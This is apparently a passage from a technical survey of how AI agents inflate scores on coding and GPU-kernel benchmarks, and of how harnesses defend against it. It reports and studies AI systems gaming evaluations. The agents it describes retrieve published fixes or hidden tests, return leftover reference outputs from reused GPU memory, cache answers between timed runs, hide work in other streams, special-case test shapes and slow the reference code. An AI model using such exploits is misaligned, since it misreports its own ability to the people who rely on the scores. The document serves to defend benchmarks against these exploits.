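Jain also had a language model read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. It classified the agent as having found the fix online in 57% of attempts and in the project history in 9%. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix, equal to about 55% of all tasks. The score fell by only 14 points under the strict harness, so most of these tasks must still have passed under it, which agrees with Dan and colleagues' result. The retrieval rate therefore overstates how much retrieval raises scores.

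The fall in the score is a better measure, but it also has problems. The strict harness removed online documentation and the project's earlier history, which an agent could have used legitimately. That loss probably did little harm, because Opus 4.6 lost the same resources and its score barely changed. Cursor's copies of the environments also predated SWE-bench's repair, so part of the fall came from a leak that newer copies no longer have.

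Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, identified four ways in which agents could get at the answers to SWE-Bench Pro:

| Channel | What the agent could find | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project history | The human fix in later commits | A new repository with a single commit |
| Local files | Hidden tests and answer files | Concealing the files |
| Internet | The published fix on sites such as GitHub | Blocking code-hosting sites |
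| Task data | Names and file paths that pointed to the fix | Anonymous task names and fewer visible details |

According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of the study, closing these channels reduced the score of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from 78.80% to 57.32%. Before that, it had opened local answer files on 103 tasks and found leaked answers online for 49. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score hardly changed, from 49.98% to 49.11%. The researchers then corrected 102 defective tasks, most of which had tests that rejected valid solutions. The corrections raised GLM-5.2's score to 59.51% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 49.93%.

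For GLM-5.2, 186 passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone cannot explain this imbalance, because it would move similar numbers of tasks in each direction. However, a net loss of 171 passes out of 731 would be 23.4 points, not the published 21.5, so the counts may come from a slightly different set of runs.

Web access doesn't always lead to cheating. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) let agents use the web on SWE-bench tasks, and a manual check found no cases where they had looked up the fix. Web access made up less than 1% of the agents' actions. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models with the largest drops in Cursor's comparison.

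Models can also score highly without open access. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 tasks after repairs and removals, under a protocol that let the agent's environment connect only to the model. Dan and colleagues caution that the fixes were public before these models finished training, so their protocol cannot rule out memorisation. Isolation also does not make up for weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found wrong solutions that passed on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. One contained a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

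### Agents that keep searching

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on hard problems from real software projects, in an environment with no leaked answers. Nearly every model still tried to find one. They first searched the project history for the fix, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems, and the models differed widely in how often they tried and how far they went.

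Another benchmark, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), asks a model to build a working AI agent. Its developers flagged attempts to find hidden data or probe the grading system in 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the scaffold. None succeeded, because they had kept all the answers out of the environment.

Permitting only a short list of sites is safer than trying to block every site that might leak answers. With SWE-Bench Pro V2's network restrictions in place, the harness allowed only connections to the model, and it refused a request for a software library that Gemini had disguised as model traffic. Zheng and colleagues instead blocked a list of code-hosting sites, which leaves open any site they did not think of. Such sites can contain answers. In Cursor's study, one agent found a page that had copied both the hidden tests and the fix from SWE-bench.

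Researchers disagree about why models search for answers. Gui argues that they learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and that the behaviour is not a sign of intelligence. The experiment with Qwen3-32B supports this explanation, as does Z.ai's own report that GLM-5.2 learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Jain attributes the behaviour to growing capability, arguing that models become more resourceful as they get smarter.

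Cursor's results fit parts of both explanations. Newer Claude models lost more points than older ones, as Jain's explanation would predict, but GPT models did not show the same increase. This suggests that capability alone does not determine how much a model cheats. Gui's study examined finished models, so it cannot show where they learned to cheat. The instructions also matter, since Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

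### Should agents have history and the web?

Professional programmers routinely read a project's history and search the web. An evaluation that removes both might therefore test a different skill from the one employers need. Anthropic's guide says an agent under evaluation should work roughly as it does in actual use.

Removing commits made after the task's starting point makes the task more realistic, because the programmer who originally fixed the bug could not have read them. That programmer could read earlier commits, which often explain why the code is written the way it is. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes a clean-up that keeps the earlier history and deletes everything after the starting point. Cursor's harness and Zheng and colleagues' version remove both, leaving a single commit. This is easier to check for leaks, but it takes away information that a real programmer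 would have.

Web access is harder to restrict, because the same site may hold both the documentation and the fix. Every task in these benchmarks has a published fix, but a new bug in a company's own software does not, so a high score with open web access may be weak evidence of how the agent would handle the new bug. Copying a published fix can still be good engineering, since few employers would want their staff to re-solve a bug that another programmer has already repaired in a public library.

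Jain accepts that some evaluations should include web access, and asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure and to describe their set-up. He prefers tasks from private code, because agents can then use the web normally without finding the answer there, but outsiders cannot inspect these tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects to companies publishing scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can check.

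OpenAI stopped recommending the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, public or private, to publish an audit trail that includes its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Reporting scores with and without open access, as Cursor did, would answer much of the realism objection. The open score measures what an agent can achieve with all its usual tools, and the restricted score better predicts how it would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

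## Results left in GPU memory and caches

Speed benchmarks often run the reference and the candidate on the same GPU moments apart, so the reference's output may still be in GPU memory when the candidate starts. Starting a new container and blocking the network do not clear that memory.

### How a GPU program gets memory

A GPU has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory, and a program has to request a block of it to store an array. Requests to the GPU's driver are slow, so PyTorch uses an allocator, which manages a pool of blocks. When the program has finished with an array, the allocator marks its block as free but keeps it for a later request of a suitable size. Lin and colleagues report that in their own harness, the memory PyTorch holds back can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

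The allocator does not erase a block before reusing it. Erasing takes time and is usually unnecessary, because a kernel normally overwrites the whole block with its results. A programmer can ask for an array of zeros, but an uninitialised array is faster to create and is the usual choice for an output. An uninitialised array contains whatever data was last left in the block.

### How a candidate that computes nothing can pass

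Suppose the task is to double every number in an array, and the test input is 3, 1, 4. The harness runs the reference first.

| Step | Contents of the block |
| --- | --- |
| The reference requests an output array and receives the block | Old, unrelated values |
| The reference writes its answer | 6, 2, 8 |
| The harness saves a copy of the answer elsewhere and frees the block | 6, 2, 8 |
| The candidate requests an output array of the same size and receives the same block | 6, 2, 8 |
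| The candidate returns the array without writing to it | 6, 2, 8 |
| The harness compares the array with its saved copy and finds a match | 6, 2, 8 |

The empty candidate also finishes almost instantly. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 0.01 milliseconds, the harness reports a 200x speedup.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists "no-op kernels with memory reuse" among the common kinds of reward hacking it has seen on KernelBench. In these cases, it says, the evaluation code reads the candidate's output from the same memory region as the reference's.

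Testing more inputs does not help, because the harness runs the reference on each new input just before the candidate, and the leftover values are always the right answer for that input. KernelBench's five random inputs would catch a candidate that had memorised one answer, but not one that returns these leftover values.

The flaw can also hide unintentional bugs. Baronio and colleagues, who found it in KernelBench's harness while training their model, point out that a kernel could compute only part of the output correctly and still pass. For example, a kernel that skipped the last few elements of an array would pass because the reference had already filled them in.

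Baronio and colleagues fixed the problem by running the candidate before the reference. This works only if each trial uses a new input, because the memory block may still hold the reference's answer from the previous trial. The candidate also handles the input first, so the harness should give the candidate and the reference separate copies.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, left the original order unchanged but kept the reference's output in memory until the comparison was over. The allocator cannot reuse a block that is still in use, so the candidate gets a different one. This requires enough memory for one extra output. Their harness also rejects candidates that modify the input arrays.

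A harness could fill the candidate's output array with an obviously wrong value before the candidate runs. Any element the candidate failed to write would then show up as an error.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of memory reuse involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI released in February 2025. The system used several language models to write kernels for the 250 KernelBench tasks in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. The company claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.52 on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and speedups of 50 or more for a few operations.

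Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the large gains. One of them, a Twitter user called main_horse, helped Sakana identify the cause. The paper's limitations section now says that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". The company's public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says "in a number of cases" instead. Sakana then strengthened the harness. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that corrected results would probably be "closer to the 10% to 100% level" (a speedup of about 1.1× to 2×), according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

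A few false passes barely change the median speedup, but they can account for most of the record speedups. Sakana's search method probably made this problem worse. In each round, the system showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for a better one. A kernel that does nothing is about as fast as possible, so it would tend to become an example for later rounds. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels marked as verified and suggested training other models on them, so any that had passed because of the memory flaw would have been bad training examples too.

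Memory reuse does not explain all of the inflated numbers. In a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they left out tasks with design flaws, the average fell to 1.49. They give two examples of the flaws:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference carries out a full matrix multiplication, although scaling each row gives the same answer. A kernel that scaled the rows was 51 times as fast.
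- Another task applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to 1, to lists containing a single number. The result is always 1, and a kernel with that value written into it was 124 times as fast.

Both kernels give correct answers for these tasks, and the first is arguably a real improvement on a poor reference. The filter removed nearly half of the tasks, mostly because a language model judged the reference to be inefficient, so it may have discarded some real gains. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore evidence about weak tasks, but not strong evidence of how often memory reuse occurred. That paper's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels on several input configurations and starting states, which makes it harder for a kernel that works only for one special case to pass.

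### Results saved between timing runs

SOL-ExecBench times each kernel in three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and reports the mean. If the input stays the same across these runs, a candidate needs to compute the output only once. Lin and colleagues saw agents write kernels that stored the output during the correctness check and then copied it during the timed runs.

Caching of this kind is normal when the same request comes up often. Here the harness repeats the input only to take measurements, and a user with new data each time would gain nothing. Tam and colleagues' rules for agents sensibly allow a kernel to specialise for the declared array sizes, the number format and the type of GPU, but not for particular input values, memory addresses, random seeds or the number of times it has run.

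Lin and colleagues' harness copies the inputs before every run, but a new copy doesn't always get a new address. If the harness frees one copy and requests another of the same size, the allocator may return the same block, and the agents' kernels used addresses to recognise repeated inputs. The harness therefore places the inputs in a buffer reserved in advance and shifts their position by 256 bytes on every iteration. This needs little extra space, about 46 kilobytes for 180 shifts.

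Changing the address does not help if a kernel checks the input values themselves. To catch this, Lin and colleagues run several correctness trials with different random inputs, so an answer stored in one trial fails in the next. They also have a language model look for caching in the source code. A stricter harness would also change the values between timed runs and check some of the timed outputs. It could prepare the new inputs while the timer is stopped, which would lengthen the evaluation without changing the measured times.

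Random inputs expose a stored answer only if the correct answer changes with the input, and on some of the original KernelBench tasks it barely changed. Tam and colleagues excluded three tasks whose outputs were zero, or so close to zero that a kernel returning only zeros would pass. Lange and colleagues filtered out tasks whose outputs stayed between −0.01 and 0.01 or varied by less than 0.01 across random inputs. The Stanford lab repaired many such tasks in KernelBench v0.1. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions, although the default is still the normal distribution.

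The reference can also carry results from one run to the next. Some KernelBench tasks use recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while updating a record called the hidden state. In the original version, the network kept this state between calls, so one call could affect the next. Version 0.1 makes the hidden state an explicit input and output of each call.

### The hardware cache

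A GPU keeps recently used data in its L2 cache, which is smaller and faster than its main memory. When a kernel runs twice on the same array, the second run may read the data from the cache and finish sooner. The measured time is then shorter than it would be for a user whose data has to come from main memory, even though nobody cheated. The size of the error depends on how much of the data fits in the cache, so it can differ between the reference and the candidate.

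Lin and colleagues clear the cache by writing zeros to a 256 MB buffer before every timed run. This pushes out the earlier data as long as the buffer is larger than the cache. The GPU they use, NVIDIA's B200, can move 8 terabytes per second, so each clearing takes at least:

$$\frac{256 \text{ MB}}{8 \text{ TB/s}} = 0.032 \text{ ms}$$

For 150 timed runs that adds up to about 5 milliseconds, which is a small price for more comparable timings.

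Lin and colleagues also describe clearing the cache as a defence against saved results, but it offers little protection. A stored output remains in the GPU's main memory after the harness clears the cache, so the candidate can still read it, only slightly more slowly.

In a working AI model, a kernel often reads data that the previous kernel has just written, and some of that data may still be in the cache. Timing with an empty cache is therefore not always realistic, but it at least gives the candidate and reference code the same starting point.

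### Times that are too short

The Stanford lab recommends another check, which does not depend on knowing how a candidate avoided the work. The harness calculates the shortest time in which the GPU could possibly do the task:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

The lab's example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029, so a kernel that computes the product can't finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A candidate that copies a stored answer moves about 67 MB, which takes the H100 only about 0.02 milliseconds at full speed, far below that limit.

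The check is best at catching large time savings. Most legitimate kernels take well over the minimum time, so a candidate could skip part of the work and still have a plausible time. For very simple tasks, such as doubling every number, copying a stored answer moves as much data as computing a new one. The check would miss the copying, but it wouldn't make the candidate any faster.

A time below the limit does not prove cheating, because SOL-ExecBench calculates its limits from array sizes and ignores the arrays' contents. A kernel that exploits a pattern in the data, as in the diagonal matrix task, might legitimately beat the limit. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit. The same check can reveal work that a candidate has hidden from the timer.

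### Separate processes and LeftoverLocals

PyTorch's allocator manages memory for one process, so if the reference and the candidate run in separate processes, the candidate's allocator cannot allocate it a block from the reference's pool. This prevents the usual form of memory reuse, provided that the harness also keeps the expected output out of the candidate's process. The candidate can still cache results between timed runs, because those runs all take place in its own process. Starting a new process for every run would remove results held in memory, but it would be slow, and the candidate might still save them to a file.

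Separating processes on a GPU also depends on the hardware and driver clearing the data each process leaves behind. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) that some GPUs did not fully clear this data. Tyler Sorensen found the flaw in local memory, a small, fast working area that kernels use during a calculation. In the test, one program repeatedly wrote marker values to local memory, while another read local memory without first writing to it and looked for leftover data. On affected GPUs, a program could read data from other processes and other users. The researchers believed enough data leaked to reconstruct a language model's response to another user.

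The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, and the fixes varied:

- AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers, another kind of working storage, between them.
- Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips and some specific devices, according to Crouse (2024), in *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*.
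- Qualcomm patched some devices through a firmware update, and Imagination issued a fix in December 2023, as reported by Kundu, in *A new vulnerability affecting Apple, AMD, and Qualcomm GPUs*. Many devices were still vulnerable at the time of the article.

KernelBench results and SOL-ExecBench mostly involve NVIDIA hardware. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure of the LeftoverLocals leak, notes that the researchers did not observe it on NVIDIA devices. However, the *LeftoverLocals* paper cites earlier academic work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked memory between processes and between virtualised environments.

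For a benchmark, the danger is much smaller than with a shared allocator. A candidate would have to assemble a correct output from fragments of the reference's intermediate work, whereas a block reused by the allocator contains the finished answer. Trail of Bits was concerned with private data and did not test evaluation harnesses.

A harness designer can avoid most of the remaining risk by separating the reference's two jobs, which are producing the expected outputs and providing a baseline time. The harness can compute the expected outputs in advance on another GPU and store them where the candidate cannot read them. The reference must be timed on the same GPU as the candidate, but the timing run can use different inputs from the correctness check. Any results it leaves in memory will then be for inputs that the check does not use.

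## Timers, numerical settings and hardware state

Two programs that take turns on one GPU share its clock speed and temperature. If they run in one process, they also share PyTorch's numerical settings. All of these affect how long a kernel takes. They therefore affect a speed benchmark's score, which is calculated from two running times, even though they don't reveal the answer to a task.

Suppose the reference normally takes 10 milliseconds and the candidate takes 8. The speedup is 10 / 8 = 1.25, and an error in either time changes it:

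| Situation | Reference time | Candidate time | Reported speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both times are accurate | 10 ms | 8 ms | 1.25 |
| A shared setting slows the reference | 40 ms | 8 ms | 5 |
| The timer misses most of the candidate's work | 10 ms | 2 ms | 5 |

An engineer who sees only the speedup can't tell whether the reference was slowed or the candidate's time was undercounted. If the harness saves both times, the engineer can at least notice when the reference took, for example, four times as long as usual.

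Zhong and colleagues report an extreme case from KernelBench, on a task that averages neighbouring values in a three-dimensional array. An attacking agent got a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing the reference code. It had read the verifier's source code and noticed that it could change the ratio of the two running times by altering either one. Agents without the source made 49 attempts on the same task, and none slowed the reference. Such agents may still do so occasionally, because even if they slowed it in 6% of attempts, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases in 49 attempts.

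### TF32 and the choice of baseline

PyTorch usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. TF32 is a faster mode for multiplying matrices on NVIDIA GPUs. It keeps the same range of sizes but rounds each input to about three digits so that the GPU can use its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. One PyTorch setting turns TF32 on or off for every ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication in the process.

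*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at up to eight times for large multiplications. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured a factor of 2.4 in its own kernels.

KernelBench originally timed its references with TF32 off. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one. On tasks that chain several operations, the same GPT-5.5 kernels had an average speedup of 1.67 against a reference with TF32 off and 0.88 against one with TF32 on. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, although that drop also reflects stricter correctness tests. With TF32 on, no model averaged above 1 at any difficulty level.

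Getting the higher numbers didn't require cheating, since a kernel that called NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on would have beaten the old reference. The old baseline is also defensible, because PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication by default and some users need the extra digits. The comparison becomes misleading when the candidate and the reference use different precisions.

Benchmarks differ on whether a candidate may use lower-precision arithmetic. Lin and colleagues allow it if the kernel's inputs and outputs keep the required format and the results meet a tight error limit. Tam and colleagues forbid it altogether. Their rule is clearer, but a programmer can break it by accident. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, leaving the precision option unset gave exactly the same result as TF32, a lower-precision format, in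 all nine test cases.

### Restoring settings before timing

In a shared process, the candidate can also change the TF32 setting that the reference will use. If the benchmark's official configuration has TF32 on, a candidate that turns it off slows any reference that depends on matrix multiplication. If the official configuration has it off, a candidate that turns it on may make its own calculations faster but less accurate.

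Tam and colleagues' harness, published in November 2026, handles both cases. It records the relevant numerical settings and restores the required configuration before timing the reference, so the candidate's changes no longer affect the baseline. It also rejects any candidate that modifies a prohibited precision or library setting, because restoring the settings afterwards would not correct the candidate's own time.

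This protects only the settings that the harness designer listed, and a new version of PyTorch may add others. Starting a fresh process for the reference is more thorough because it resets every setting to its starting value.

Library auto-tuning can also affect timings. NVIDIA's neural-network library contains several algorithms for the same operation, and the fastest one depends on the array sizes and the GPU. With auto-tuning on, PyTorch has the library try the alternatives the first time an operation runs on a new size, then reuse the fastest. This search slows the first call, so a harness needs warm-up runs to exclude it from the measured time. If auto-tuning is on for the candidate and off for the reference, part of the speedup may come from the better choice of algorithm. Another job running during the search can also cause the library to pick a poor algorithm and keep using it.

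### Random seeds

Programs generate random test inputs from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. By default, candidate and reference code in the same PyTorch process share random-number generators. Even a candidate that isn't cheating advances the sequence when it draws random numbers, so the reference may then start with different inputs or model weights and give a different answer. Setting the seed again before each use prevents this accidental mismatch.

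A fixed seed also makes the test inputs predictable to any candidate that has access to it. To prevent this, the harness can choose the seed after receiving the candidate and generate the inputs in a separate process. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, offers an optional second correctness trial with new inputs, which the default leaderboard procedure omits. The trial also alters every array of decimal numbers by 0.01, so the inputs change even if the generator has been forced to repeat its output.

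A new random seed changes the input values but not the range they come from. In the version of KernelBench that Zhang and colleagues tested, the random inputs all lay between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's array shape and returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×. No seed would have exposed this, but Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests did, because they also multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1.

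### Work that the timer misses

When a program starts a GPU kernel, the main processor adds the kernel to a queue, called a stream, and immediately moves on to the next code. Queuing the kernel might take 0.01 milliseconds even if running it takes 5. A timer that stops as soon as the processor moves on therefore measures only the queuing time.

The usual solution is to place a marker in the stream before and after the kernel, wait for the GPU to finish, and read the time between the markers. *StarSD* (2026), a paper on making language models respond faster, times its models this way. If a harness uses the CPU's clock instead, waiting for the GPU adds an error. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares three GPU programming languages, found that the CPU took about 0.13 milliseconds to wake up after a wait. The delay affected the languages unevenly and made one language's slowest timings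 four times as long as they should have been. The paper's harness now starts several kernels in each timed period and divides the total time by the number of kernels. With ten kernels, the delay adds only about 0.013 milliseconds to each.

A GPU can also run several streams at once. Timing markers in one stream record when that stream reaches them, so they don't account for a kernel still running in another. If that kernel finishes before the harness checks the answer, the candidate passes with a time close to zero. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common forms of reward hacking on KernelBench. It can also happen innocently, because programmers use extra streams to run independent work in parallel.

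Lin and colleagues saw agents move work to other streams and to background threads, which run alongside a program's main thread. In one submission, the candidate recorded GPU operations for later replay, but the recording left out the kernel that did the calculation. The kernel ran once during the recording and produced a correct output, so the timed replays did no work. Lin and colleagues count this as an exploit, though a programmer unfamiliar with the recording tool could do the same by mistake.

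To catch hidden work, Lin and colleagues' harness waits for the whole GPU to finish, including kernels already running in other streams. It also monitors the number of active threads, because a background thread might not have started its kernel yet. Finally, it forbids extra streams, so legitimate candidates may be unable to match a baseline that uses several. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because large kernels usually gain little from extra streams. Gao and colleagues also restrict extra streams, because their tools cannot yet detect every stream reliably.

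A timer outside the candidate's process can count hidden work without having to find it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets 31 kernel-writing tasks taken from real changes to AI software and puts each candidate kernel back into that software. Where a task includes a speed test, a separate client program measures how long a language model takes to answer a request. The client keeps timing until the answer arrives, so it counts work in any stream, thread or process that the answer depends on. The candidate also can't replace the client's clock, which runs in another process.

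The price is a much less sensitive measurement. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole response by only about 2.6%:

$$\frac{1}{0.95 + 0.05/2} \approx 1.026$$

Average speedups in Huang and colleagues' tests were close to 1. These averages fairly reflect what a user would notice, but ordinary variation in response times could easily hide a real improvement to one kernel.

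### Clock speed and heat

A GPU changes its clock speed as it heats up or approaches its power limit. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that an H100's clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during a single long matrix multiplication. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), clock speed typically differs by 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart.

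The order of the runs matters because the GPU's clock speed can change during a session. *What Irregularity Costs* reports one session in which the clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. A harness that timed the reference at the start and the candidate at the end could have measured a speedup of up to 1.8x for identical code. Heat can instead lower the clock speed, so a demanding candidate that runs first may slow the reference.

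Many evaluators lock the GPU's clock speed. Lin and colleagues fix NVIDIA's B200 at 1,500 MHz. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* describes running a heavy test load for about 1.5 seconds and locking the clock at the median speed observed. Locking at the advertised maximum would not work, because the GPU can't sustain it under load. Gao and colleagues instead run a demanding warm-up until the chip settles at its highest sustained speed.

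Locking the GPU's clock speed helps only if the lock applies to both the reference and the candidate. NVIDIA's kernel profiler sets its own lower clock speed by default. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that this made the same kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower. Timing the reference in the profiler and the candidate in an ordinary run would therefore show a large speedup that did not exist.

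The locked clock speed can also change the measured speedup, even when the reference and candidate both run at it. The lock slows arithmetic but not the GPU's main memory. Suppose the reference spends all its time on arithmetic and the candidate all its time waiting for memory. Halving the clock speed would raise the reference's time from 10 to 20 milliseconds, leave the candidate's at 8, and double the speedup from 1.25 to 2.5. Real kernels do both, so the distortion is usually smaller, but a speedup measured at 1,500 MHz may not hold at the clock speed a customer uses.

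Changing the clock lock on an NVIDIA GPU normally requires administrator rights, so running candidates under an ordinary account and checking the clock afterwards gives good protection against deliberate changes. Heat is harder to control because any program can produce it.

### Other jobs on the machine

Other jobs running on the same GPU can distort a kernel's timing, but they don't change the result of a correctness check, though they may delay it. *KREX* (2026), a system for testing kernels on shared GPUs, therefore gives a job sole use of the hardware only while it times a kernel. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* will not start if another process is using much of the GPU's memory.

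Brief interruptions can still distort the mean. If 99 runs take 2 milliseconds and one takes 102, the mean is 3 milliseconds and the median is 2. Tam and colleagues switched from the mean to the median because their timings varied more than the 3% reported for the original KernelBench. The median does not correct for a change that lasts for the whole measurement, such as a lower clock speed.

Alternating the reference and the candidate is meant to handle slower changes, since both then run under similar conditions. *What Irregularity Costs* does this for its three languages and compares the first half of each set of results with the second to check that it worked. The benefit depends on how closely the two sides' errors move together. If each time has variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is:

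$$\text{Var}(T_{\text{reference}} - T_{\text{candidate}}) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

Pairing removes 90% of the variance when the paired measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and none when they are uncorrelated. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) found a correlation of −0.001 across 1,354 pairs on a shared AI chip. Other users' jobs and the time of day had no measurable effect there, so the noise probably came from how the chip's software started each job. Evaluators need to measure the noise on their own machines before relying on pairing.

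### Memory limits and infrastructure noise

Machine settings also affect benchmarks that don't measure speed. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (early 2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processor capacity, keeping the tasks and harness the same.

| Resource allowance | Attempts that failed because of the infrastructure | Change in success rate |
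| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the task's specification | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any container that exceeded its resource allowance, even for a moment. Tripling the allowance prevented most of these failures but barely changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while failures fell by 1.6 points. The agents were using the extra resources to solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before.

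On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before these models write any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which model scores higher, even though both approaches are valid.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points in a test with 227 problems and 10 attempts at each. Anthropic saw the same pattern across its own models but did not rigorously test other developers' models. It advises benchmark designers to specify both a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off. It also advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

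Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer time-outs and errors than version 3.0. The agent now has eight hours for each task. Generous limits make the results steadier, but they also favour models that work for a long time. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on its leaderboard run and still sometimes ran out of time, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

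Scores would still vary on identical machines, because models behave differently from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point lead from one run each is weak evidence that one model is better, and Anthropic's threshold looks lenient.

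### Physical limits and the SOL score

The Stanford lab calculated a minimum time of about 0.14 milliseconds for its 4096 × 4096 matrix multiplication by dividing 137 billion operations by the H100's peak rate of 990 trillion per second for BF16, a 16-bit number format. The lab says that times very close to this limit should also be checked, because real kernels never use the hardware perfectly.

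The limit depends on the number format and the clock speed, so an evaluator has to state both. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) calculates the limits for a multiplication of the same size with 32-bit inputs, and scales the H100's peak rate down to match a clock locked at 1,500 MHz. FP16 in the table is another 16-bit format.

| Format used for the arithmetic | Clock | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Minimum time |
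| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | Full speed | 990 | 0.14 ms |
| TF32 | Full speed | 495 | 0.28 ms |
| TF32 | 1,500 MHz | 375 | 0.37 ms |
| FP16 | 1,500 MHz | 750 | 0.18 ms |

If a kernel that should use TF32 finishes in 0.25 milliseconds at 1,500 MHz, it ran faster than the TF32 limit allows, but not faster than the FP16 limit allows. It most likely reduced the precision. A harness that checked the time only against the full-speed BF16 limit would have missed this.

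SOL-ExecBench builds the limit into its score. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest a chip could possibly go. If *T*_b is the time of a baseline solution, *T*_SOL the physical limit and *T*_k the candidate's time, the score is:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 100 and the candidate takes 75, the score is 50 / (25 + 50), or about 0.67.

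This score limits the effect of an incorrect baseline. If an error raised the baseline from 100 to 400 microseconds, the speedup would go from 1.33 to 5.33, but the score would rise only from 0.67 to 0.93. The score would still be wrong, so the baseline also needs protection. Lin and colleagues use baseline timings prepared in advance.

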